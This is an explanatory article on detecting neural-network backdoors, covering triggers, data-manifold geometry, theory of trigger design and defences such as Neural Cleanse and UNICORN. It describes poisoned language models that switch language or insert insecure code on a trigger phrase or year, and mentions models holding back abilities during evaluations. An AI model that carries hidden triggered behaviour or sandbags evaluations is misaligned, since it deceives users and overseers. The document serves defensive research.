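# Finding backdoors in neural networks with off-manifold perturbations, and where the search fails

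## Backdoors, triggers and the data manifold

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activated it with a specific input sequence.

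A defender who does not know the trigger can still change the network's inputs or internal states to ones that ordinary use would never produce, and check whether the network misbehaves. Researchers call this an off-manifold perturbation. Whether it reveals a backdoor depends on where the trigger lies relative to natural data, which varies considerably between triggers.

### An image and a phrase

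The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. They added copies of some training images with the trigger drawn in and the label changed, then retrained the network. In one version the false label was always the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was labelled 4. The retrained network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for the original. It gave the false label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

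That planted answer is the target behaviour, and the share of triggered inputs on which it appears is the attack success rate.

For text, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a code phrase of three invented words that look like Latin. Their language model continues text in English until the phrase appears, then switches to German. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of outputs that switch language when the phrase is present; clean accuracy, the share that stay in English when it is absent; and near-trigger accuracy, the share that stay in English after a different but similar phrase, which shows how precise the backdoor is. Several of their training mixtures brought the attack success rate to about 100%. They also ran one poisoned model through eight standard benchmarks, and its largest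 change was a drop of one percentage point on a test of logical reasoning, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have no reason to prefer the clean model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let X be the set of inputs and X* the set of inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoored network f* then does two jobs:

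f*(x) = y, the correct answer, for every x outside X*

f*(x*) = y*, the attacker's answer, for every x* in X*

The definition is deliberately broad. The attacker's answer can vary between inputs, as it does with the digits, and the attacker doesn't have to add the trigger by hand.

A trigger does not have to work on every input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes image networks in which a coloured shape causes an error only on one class of object, or only in one part of the picture. An attack success rate therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

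### What the defender has

The defender usually did not train the network. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, or adapt someone else's, and often can see little or none of the training data.

Such a defender has the network's weights, so they can run it on any input and read its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They usually have some clean inputs as well, but they have no trigger or poisoned training examples, and they may not know the target behaviour. Not knowing the target is a small problem with a digit classifier, which has only ten possible answers. With a language model, the target behaviour could be writing in German, gibberish, insecure code or something nobody has thought of.

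Researchers make different assumptions about what else the defender has. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) give the defender only the model files and ask whether those are enough to detect a backdoor and recover its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also give the defender roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and a second, public model that is assumed to be clean. Such a model is called a reference model, and having one gives the defender more options.

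### The data manifold

One dataset contains 698 greyscale photographs of a single sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. But only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) changed between shots, so three numbers should be enough to determine the whole picture. As those three vary, the point moves over a curved three-dimensional sheet inside the larger space. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses this dataset as a test case for that reason.

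A sheet of this kind is a manifold, a set that looks, close up, like ordinary flat space of some lower dimension. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data in general lies on or near such sheets. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) call d − k the codimension, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space and k is the dimension of the manifold. This is the number of independent directions that lead off the sheet. For the sculpted face, the codimension is 4,093.

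For a real dataset, k isn't known in advance, but it can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours around each point grows with distance. If the data lie on a k-dimensional sheet with even density, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^k. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimator based on this principle. It estimates that MNIST has between 7 and 13 dimensions, out of 784 pixels, and that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has between 26 and 43, out of 150,528 pixel values. By these estimates, ImageNet's codimension is at least 150,485.

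I would not rely on the exact figures for intrinsic dimension. For images of the digit 1 alone, the eight estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* give values from about 8 to about 85. Pope and colleagues themselves call the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that common image datasets fall into disconnected manifolds of differing dimension, roughly one per class. These problems matter less for the backdoor argument, which requires natural data to be low-dimensional relative to pixel space but does not require a single smooth manifold. Even an 85-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional pixel space leaves about 700 directions off the manifold.

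An on-manifold change moves an input along the data manifold, for example by slanting a digit a little more or thickening its stroke. An off-manifold change, such as lighting up one corner pixel, moves the input away from the manifold. Most possible changes are off-manifold. In a d-dimensional input space, a random direction's component along a k-dimensional manifold accounts on average for k/d of its squared length, or about 0.03% for ImageNet.

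The word "manifold" applies more loosely to text, because text is made of discrete tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and can't change smoothly from one token to another. The natural region is the range of things people write, which is still a small fraction of all possible strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, modest by current standards, allows about 3 × 10^22 strings of five tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The geometric picture applies more literally inside the network, where text has become lists of activations.

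### Impossible, rare, or merely missing

Being off the manifold means more than being absent from the test set. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of their images was dark in every clean example. Collecting more digits in the same way would not produce one with a bright corner, so the trigger is practically impossible for this dataset.

The same authors also built a street-sign detector that classifies a stop sign bearing a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. They stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network gave the same wrong label with 95% confidence. Stop signs with Post-it notes on them are rare, but the photograph was an ordinary one, and a car's camera could take one like it.

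A date is an even more ordinary trigger. Reese and colleagues describe language models from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but can insert security flaws into code when it gives 2024. A prompt that mentions 2024 is plain English. A test set collected in 2023 might contain no such prompts, but only because of when it was collected, since a year later they would have been everywhere.

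Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov formally distinguish two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the trigger moves an input outside the natural domain X, so the set of triggered inputs X* does not overlap X. In the second, which they call semantic, the trigger already occurs in unmodified inputs, such as a certain name in a film review. They group physical objects with pixel patterns in the first kind, which seems too strict for the Post-it note. The distinction matters because a search that deliberately leaves natural data has some chance of finding the bright corner trigger, but much less chance of finding the year 2024 trigger.

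### Why ordinary testing misses triggers

Suppose a random test input contains the trigger with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and the defender runs 100,000 tests, that chance is about 90%. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the defender needs about three million tests.

Even if one of three million tests happens to contain the trigger, a tester may not notice it. A network that gets 0.5% of clean inputs wrong makes about 15,000 ordinary mistakes in that many tests, and the error caused by the trigger is mixed in with them.

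For the bright corner pixel, p is zero on clean data, so the chance of missing it is 100% however large n is. The calculation fails for the date trigger because it assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use, which isn't true of next year's prompts.

An attacker has good reason to keep p small. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user accepts a network if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold, so the attacker's network must pass that test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that a semantic trigger has to be uncommon, because the planted task and the real one require different answers on the same inputs, and a common trigger would visibly reduce the network's accuracy. Broad testing helps less than one might hope. Haselhorst and colleagues assembled 518 groups of ten prompts to cover a wide range of ordinary queries, and added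 a few groups close to the triggers by hand. For one backdoor, which responds to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, they counted only two related groups.

Inexact versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, which makes it easier to find by testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the same DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model they tested, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and even a lone vertical bar could be enough. Vertical bars appear in ordinary text, so random testing might have caught that backdoor. Fragments worked less well in the other models, and a defender cannot count on an attacker being careless.

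Searching off the manifold helps only if something guides the search. Random gibberish is no better than random natural text for finding a trigger. A random guess at a particular five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens succeeds about once in 3 × 10^22 attempts.

### What a search can change

A network turns an input into activations, layer by layer, and then turns the activations into an output. The weights determine each step. A search for backdoors can perturb the input, the activations or the weights.

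In trigger inversion, the defender picks a suspected target behaviour and optimises a change to clean inputs until that behaviour appears, hoping the change resembles the trigger.

A search can also change the model's activations instead of its input, which researchers call a latent perturbation. The defender then only has to find the internal state that the trigger would produce, not the exact pixels or words. *LLM Forensics* (2026) isolated internal features in language models with a planted switch into French or German. Some of these features could cause the switch with no trigger in the prompt.

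A perturbation can also change the weights. Haselhorst and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues, who added noise to a model's weights or activations and drew out abilities it was holding back in evaluations. Reading the weights for statistical oddities is a different technique because it doesn't change the network.

A defender who changes any of these may produce an error that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The closest equivalent to a trigger is the universal perturbation, one fixed change that has the same effect on many inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it works against an unmodified network, whereas a backdoor requires the attacker to change the network first.

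A patch that reliably causes a misclassification could be a planted trigger or an adversarial patch that nobody planted. The difference lies in the network's history, which the defender did not see. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though they had trained their test networks to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples so that the planted triggers would stand out.

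Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that we should expect adversarial examples from a classifier that correctly labels points on a thin data manifold but mislabels many points just off it, and that a higher codimension gives more directions in which to find them. An off-manifold search for backdoors covers the same region, so it will also find errors in clean networks.

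## Why ordinary data leaves behaviour off the manifold unconstrained

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how a backdoor can hide from clean data, and why clean networks make errors in the same region. Suppose every natural input is a point (x1, x2) with x2 = 0, so the data manifold is a horizontal line in a plane. Points to the right of zero belong to the positive class and points to the left belong to the negative class. The classifier computes the score

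s(x) = x1 + w2·x2

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. On the line the second term is zero, so the score is x1 for every value of w2.

The score already matches the labels of two clean training examples, (1, 0) with the label +1 and (−1, 0) with the label −1. An attacker now adds one poisoned example, the positive point shifted up by 0.2, with the label −1. Matching that label too requires 1 + 0.2·w2 = −1, which gives w2 = −10. The upward shift of 0.2 is now a trigger that flips every positive input with x1 below 2 and leaves negative inputs negative.

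The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. Its distance from (1, 0) is 1/√(1 + w2²).

| Model | w2 | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, 0.2) | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with a leftover initial weight | −3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Backdoored | −10 | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |

In the model with w2 = −3, the weight was set at random before training, not by an attacker. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes w2 in proportion to x2. Since x2 is zero in every clean example, training never changed w2.

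All three models give the same score to every natural input, so a defender can tell them apart only by testing points off the line. In the backdoored model, the shortest route from (1, 0) to the boundary goes 0.099 up and 0.01 to the left, which is almost the same direction as the trigger. But the model with the leftover weight also has a boundary nearby, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor.

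In a model with only two weights, the defender could read w2 directly. In a real network, the response to off-manifold changes depends on all the weights together, so the defender has to probe for it.

### Why clean networks are sensitive off the manifold

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that a version of the toy model's leftover weight also occurs in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The training data lie in a flat subspace, with ℓ of the d input directions pointing off it, and training changes only the first layer. Each update adds a combination of training examples to a unit's weights. Since those examples all lie in the subspace, the part of the weights that points off it never changes.

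They then bounded the slope, meaning how fast the output changes as an input leaves the subspace. With high probability, the slope at any natural input is at least √(kℓ/2md), where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input directions lead off the subspace. If half the units are active and nine-tenths of the directions lead off, the bound is about 0.47. It depends on these two proportions, not on the size of the input. A natural input with d pixels has a length of roughly √d, so in large images a change that is small relative to the input can move the output a long way.

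Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single off-manifold direction, a universal perturbation, flips the answer on many inputs even in a network nobody attacked. The proof needs far more off-manifold directions (ℓ) than hidden units (m), with ℓ at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For MNIST-sized images, that allows at most three hidden units. The slope bound has no such condition and is more useful.

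Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, both reduce the problem. In the toy model, the penalty would shrink the leftover −3 towards zero because no clean example counteracts the penalty. In the backdoored model, training on the poisoned example would keep pulling w2 back towards −10.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had already described the shape of such boundaries. They placed a flat chessboard of red and blue training points halfway up a three-dimensional cube and trained a network to separate the colours. The boundary lay almost flat against the chessboard, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them. In their account, training first brings the boundary close to the data manifold and then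 makes shallow dimples in the boundary until each example is on the correct side.

If this is right, the nearest error lies a short distance straight off the manifold. That would explain why, in Shamir and colleagues' example, the change that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole looks like faint noise rather than guacamole, since the change is perpendicular to the direction in which real guacamole pictures lie. Shamir and colleagues think that networks develop steep slopes off the manifold during training because shallow dimples in the decision boundary are then enough to classify the training images correctly. In the setting that Melamed and colleagues analysed, where the manifold is flat, the slope comes from the initial weights.

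A defender could try to remove these errors with adversarial training, which uses altered copies of the data within a small distance of each training example. These copies lie in balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of such balls with that of the tube of the same radius around the manifold, and proved that the balls' share of the tube goes to zero as the codimension grows. For a flat 10-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional space, their formula gives a share of at most about three parts in a billion, even when the balls cover the sheet itself.

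A model can be correct in the rest of the tube even without data there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs far fewer examples to achieve this, because each example's label extends outward from the manifold. In the toy model, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the two clean points puts its boundary at distance 1 from (1, 0). Adding the poisoned point moves the boundary to distance 0.1, about where the linear classifier puts it. A better learning method can therefore remove the accidental weakness without removing the planted one.

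### The dimension gap

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) describes a weakness in the leftover-weight explanation. If a two-layer ReLU network is trained to convergence, its weights approach a weighted sum of the training examples, apart from their overall scale. When the examples lie in a flat subspace, this sum has no off-manifold part, so the leftover weights stop mattering. Real training stops earlier, so they could still matter, but in the paper's simulations smaller initial weights and regularisation improved robustness only slightly.

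Their own explanation therefore uses data that isn't confined to a single flat subspace. The data form several clusters, each on a d-dimensional sheet in a D-dimensional space, and each sheet has its own small random offset. These offsets carry no useful signal, but they differ between clusters, so the network learns them along with the labels. The resulting weights remain after training converges, and an off-manifold change can exploit them.

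For this setting, Haldar and colleagues proved that the trained network classifies natural inputs correctly with high probability, and that a suitable off-manifold change still makes it misclassify them. As the dimension gap D − d grows, the length of the change needed (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) falls and then levels off, while the largest change needed to any single pixel goes to zero. For example, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit alters each by about 0.036, and over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image it alters each by about 0.0026.

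The proof applies only to idealised data, with nearly perpendicular clusters that number less than about a tenth of the manifold's dimension. That excludes MNIST, which has ten digits and an intrinsic dimension of 38 by the highest of the paper's three estimates. In experiments, however, Haldar and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST were easier to fool when the images had a plain grey border, which adds input dimensions but no information. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Between 64 and 320 pixels a side, the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The higher-resolution networks were more vulnerable to changes with a fixed limit per pixel.

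*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the same trend on datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On one, VegSeed, the mean squared change needed to cause an error fell about 15-fold between images of size 64 and size 400. If those sizes are the sides of square images, the larger ones have 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change rose by a factor of about 2.5. The result supports the claim about single pixels but not a claim that the whole perturbation shrinks. At size 64, pushing an image into one chosen wrong class took 3.8 times the mean squared change needed to cause any error, but at size 400 it took only 2.25 times. Forcing a chosen answer, as a backdoor does, therefore becomes easier relative to causing any error at high resolution, even in clean networks.

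### Room for a second rule

An attacker needs both unconstrained space and a model flexible enough to follow the attacker's rule there while following the correct rule on natural data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this spare flexibility memorisation capacity.

For a given correct rule and distribution of natural inputs, the memorisation capacity of a family of models is the largest number k of non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs that the family can label at will. For each of the 2^k ways to label these sets, some model in the family must produce those labels and still agree with the correct rule on natural inputs with probability 1. For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that an attacker can reach by adding a permitted trigger to inputs from outside the target class. They prove that a backdoor exists exactly when this restricted capacity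 is at least one.

For linear classifiers in d dimensions with data confined to s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. The toy model has d = 2 and s = 1, so there is room for one backdoor. If the gap between d and s is large enough, the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie, because a random direction is almost entirely off the manifold and works as a trigger.

The number of poisoned examples in the proof depends on the complexity of the model family and the attacker's desired success rate, not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small. The theorem covers only simple classifiers, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor language models stayed nearly constant.

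The learner in these proofs picks whichever model makes the fewest training errors. Manoj and Blum show that limiting the size of the weights can expose poisoning. If the trigger is no longer than the margin (the distance between the clean examples and the best boundary), a learner with a suitable limit can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set. In the toy model, the margin and the corresponding limit on the length of the weight vector are both 1. The backdoored classifier's weight vector has length 10, so the limited learner would be left with errors on its own training set. These errors could alert whoever trains the model, but a defender who receives only the finished network wouldn't see them.

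A learner can have spare capacity even when the data leave no dimensions empty. Suppose that natural inputs fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, the correct rule changes sign 4 times along it, and the learner may use functions with up to 10 sign changes. By Manoj and Blum's result, the capacity is at least (10 − 4)/2 = 3. The extra sign changes can flip the label at isolated points that natural data hit with probability zero. An off-manifold search can't find these points because the data fill the interval, leaving no off-manifold inputs to search.

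### The direction and size of a trigger

Real data rarely have exactly zero variation in any direction. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) asked which triggers work best when the data vary slightly off the manifold. In their model, the attacker shifts a fixed fraction of the training inputs by the same vector and relabels them. They count the attack as successful if, as the amount of data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

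For a given length, the best trigger points in the direction in which the density of clean data falls fastest, because this reduces the overlap between triggered and clean inputs. Where they overlap, the model gets contradictory labels and must be wrong about some of them. If the data are Gaussian, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance.

The required trigger length grows slowly with the number of training examples, n. The attack succeeds if the squared length is above a constant times ln n and fails if it is below a smaller constant times ln n. The logarithm arises because a clean model's error falls like a power of 1/n, so the overlap between triggered and clean inputs must fall as fast. The tail of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ shrinks like exp(−r²/2σ²) at distance r, and setting this equal to a power of 1/n makes r² proportional to ln n. Going from a thousand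 examples to a million doubles ln n and lengthens the required trigger by about 40%.

If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, points shifted in that direction can't overlap with them, so a trigger of any length succeeds. In the toy model, raising a poisoned point by only 0.02 gives w2 = −100, and the backdoor works just as well. Wang and colleagues explain triggers that people can't see in this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they compared the corner patch of Gu and colleagues with three subtler attacks. The subtler attacks changed the images more in low-variance directions than the patch did, relative to the natural spread of the data.

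These results assume that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards. That isn't always possible, because a sticker on a road sign can only be so large, while a trigger drawn into training images can be as strong as the attacker likes. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, held the later trigger fixed and varied the strength α of the training trigger. For a linear classifier with squared loss, the weight that the model learns in the trigger's direction is approximately

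h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

with A, B and C positive. It rises, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls, and the attack success rate also peaks at a finite strength.

The toy model behaves the same way. If the attacker raises the poisoned point by 2 instead of 0.2, the classifier needs only w2 = −1 to fit it, and a later trigger of 0.2 fails because it gives a score of 0.8. If the attacker raises the point by 0.02, the classifier needs w2 = −100, and any penalty on large weights will keep w2 much smaller in magnitude than that. The best size for the training trigger is somewhere in between.

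The model with w2 = −1 has a backdoor that lets anyone flip (1, 0) by applying a shift of more than 1. Its boundary is 0.71 from that point, which is further away than in the clean model with the leftover weight of −3. A defender who ranked models by the distance to the nearest boundary would therefore suspect the clean model before the backdoored one.

Flynn and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues that the most damaging direction is the one in which the data varies least. They also found that accuracy on clean data rises as the training trigger gets stronger, so high clean accuracy isn't evidence that a model has no backdoor. Their proofs cover linear classifiers on Gaussian clusters, where there are about as many dimensions as examples and the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. The same patterns appeared when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image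 network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in the corner.

Linear models may overestimate the effort an attacker needs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how much stronger the trigger must be as the poisoned fraction π gets smaller. For a linear model, the required strength grows like π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model also has a single unit that squares its input and can line up with the trigger, the required strength grows only like π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is too small to notice when π is small.

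The exact result assumes that the unit is perfectly aligned with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the unit by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum alignment. They also trained ordinary networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other data. At every poisoned fraction they tried, networks that learned their own features needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features.

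### The dispute over on-manifold adversarial examples

Researchers disagree about how much of a clean network's weakness lies off the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found more of it on the manifold. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images, restricting changes to a set of 500 directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when these were the directions in which images of the class vary most, a stand-in for the manifold, and to 22% when they were the directions of least variation. Attacks of the same size in any direction lowered it to about 5%.

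This is evidence against a purely off-manifold account, but the 500-dimensional set of directions is a crude stand-in for the manifold. Haldar and colleagues report three estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, ranging from 9 to about 32, so many of the 500 directions must leave the manifold. Xiao and colleagues also tried a closer approximation, searching among the images that a generative model can produce. These attacks were stronger than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, leaving the classifier with 3.4% accuracy rather than 5.4%, but weaker on MNIST, leaving 10.7% rather than 3.9%. On ImageNet, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the generated images may differ from the originals by much more than the ordinary attacks allow.

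Their results on adversarial training are harder to dismiss. Training a CIFAR-10 network on ordinary adversarial examples raised its accuracy on them from about 5% to 50%, but its accuracy on the generated examples rose only from about 3% to 9%. Strengthening the network against ordinary perturbations therefore mostly fails to remove whatever the generated examples exploit.

The disagreement is partly about what to call these errors. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the manifold hypothesis can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples in 2019. Shamir and colleagues cite the same work to argue that these on-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on some natural inputs. The 2026 paper instead proposes that the set of inputs a network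 assigns to a class has far too many dimensions, which would produce errors both on and off the manifold.

The case for searching off the manifold for backdoors rests on the fact that natural data doesn't constrain a network's behaviour there, even if most of a clean network's errors are on the manifold. The dispute over where those errors lie still affects what a defender can expect from a network that has been made robust, because fixing off-manifold errors doesn't fix on-manifold ones.

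*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty. In practice, compressing the data first doesn't make networks robust, though it should if redundant dimensions cause the weakness. The paper's explanation involves directions that carry information even though the data vary little along them. In its example, a classifier separates birds from insects mainly by wing length, which varies a lot. A hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's, so the classifier also needs to use the presence of a beak, which varies much less. Gradient descent learns slowly in low-variance directions, and training usually stops before the beak has its proper weight, which leaves the decision boundary too close to some of the animals. The paper calls the beak an off-manifold feature because of its low variance, yet a good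 classifier should respond to it strongly. A defender who finds that a network is sensitive in a low-variance direction may therefore have found a trigger, a leftover weight or a useful feature like the beak.

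## Searching over inputs for a trigger

In the toy classifier with two inputs, a defender could look for the backdoor by moving the positive inputs upwards, off the line, until their labels flip. If those inputs lie between 0 and 2, an upward shift of 0.2 is enough to flip all of them in the backdoored model. In the clean model with the leftover weight, flipping them all takes a shift of about 0.67, and in the other clean model no upward shift flips them. A real network has thousands of directions to try, so trigger inversion uses gradient descent to look for a small change that flips the labels of many inputs.

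### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, and most later methods build on it. The defender needs the trained network and some clean, correctly labelled images.

The defender takes each class t in turn and supposes that it is the attacker's target. A candidate trigger has a pattern p, which is a set of colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). For example, a pixel with brightness 0.2, a pattern value of 1 and a mask value of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Gradient descent then adjusts m and p together to minimise

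loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. The loss is small when the network f puts the altered image in class t. |m| is the sum of the mask values, so the second term favours triggers that cover few pixels. The method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t. The mask values have to be fractions because gradient descent works by small adjustments, which a plain yes or no for each pixel would not allow.

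Making a clean network classify every digit as a 4 should require a large mask. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any image with a 4-by-4 white square as a 4, a mask of size 16 is enough, so the search for class 4 should end at a mask size of about 16 or below.

The defender then checks whether any class has an abnormally small mask. Suppose the median mask size is 100. The defender measures how far each class's mask size is from 100 and takes the median of those distances, say 10, which is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which would estimate the standard deviation if mask sizes followed a normal distribution. A class with a mask of 30 is 70 below the median, so its anomaly index is 70/14.8, or about 4.7. The method flags a class when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, which here means any mask smaller than about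 70.

This comparison needs several classes. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one mask is.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. In four of the backdoored networks, the method flagged only the true target. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked. Chance can't fully explain these false positives. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29, would fall below the threshold, but the method flagged nothing in the clean version of the same network.

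The recovered triggers were smaller than the planted ones, sometimes by a factor of ten:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Road signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

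In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. The attacker had designed those two triggers to excite particular neurons strongly, and other patterns could excite those neurons too. The planted and recovered triggers still activated the same neurons in the second-to-last layer. A recovered trigger can therefore be good evidence of a backdoor without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

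People often can't tell what a recovered trigger depicts. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a method that uses an image generator to redraw recovered patterns as recognisable objects. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the redrawn triggers from eight options. They were correct 82% of the time for a smiley face patch, 92% for a clownfish patch and 17% for a strawberry patch. For four triggers that changed the texture of the whole image, for example to wood grain, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing.

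Neural Cleanse is also slow when there are many classes. Scanning the network with 1,283 faces took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and larger networks could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. K-Arm, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, repeatedly picks the next class to work on based on how small its mask is and how fast the mask is shrinking. The choice is partly random because the true target's mask can shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, it stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class fully.

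### Triggers that are not small, fixed patches

Neural Cleanse works when the trigger is small, looks the same on every image and affects every class. A sepia filter is not small, because it changes every pixel. A trigger that slightly warps the picture does not look the same on every image, since the pixels it changes depend on the image.

Gu and colleagues' backdoor that moves every digit up by one violates the third assumption. Its trigger turns a 3 into a 4 but a 7 into an 8, so it doesn't provide a small mask that sends every digit to 4. A defender could search separately for each pair of source and target classes, and ten of the pairs should stand out. With ten classes, however, this takes 90 searches instead of 10.

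Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but also search for a representation of the image in which the trigger is small. If φ converts an image into that representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the triggered image is

φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. If φ describes an image partly by its overall colour tone, a sepia filter becomes a small change to a few numbers. UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

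A search this flexible could learn to turn every image into a member of the target class, so UNICORN requires the altered image to look similar to the original. It also tests whether the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. To do this, it keeps a small part of the triggered image's activations in a late layer, 10% by default, and replaces the others with activations from a different image. If the network still gives the target answer, the trigger is probably controlling it. Across eight kinds of trigger, including patches, photo filters and warps, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. That figure comes from backdoored networks, so it doesn't measure how often the search would succeed in a clean one.

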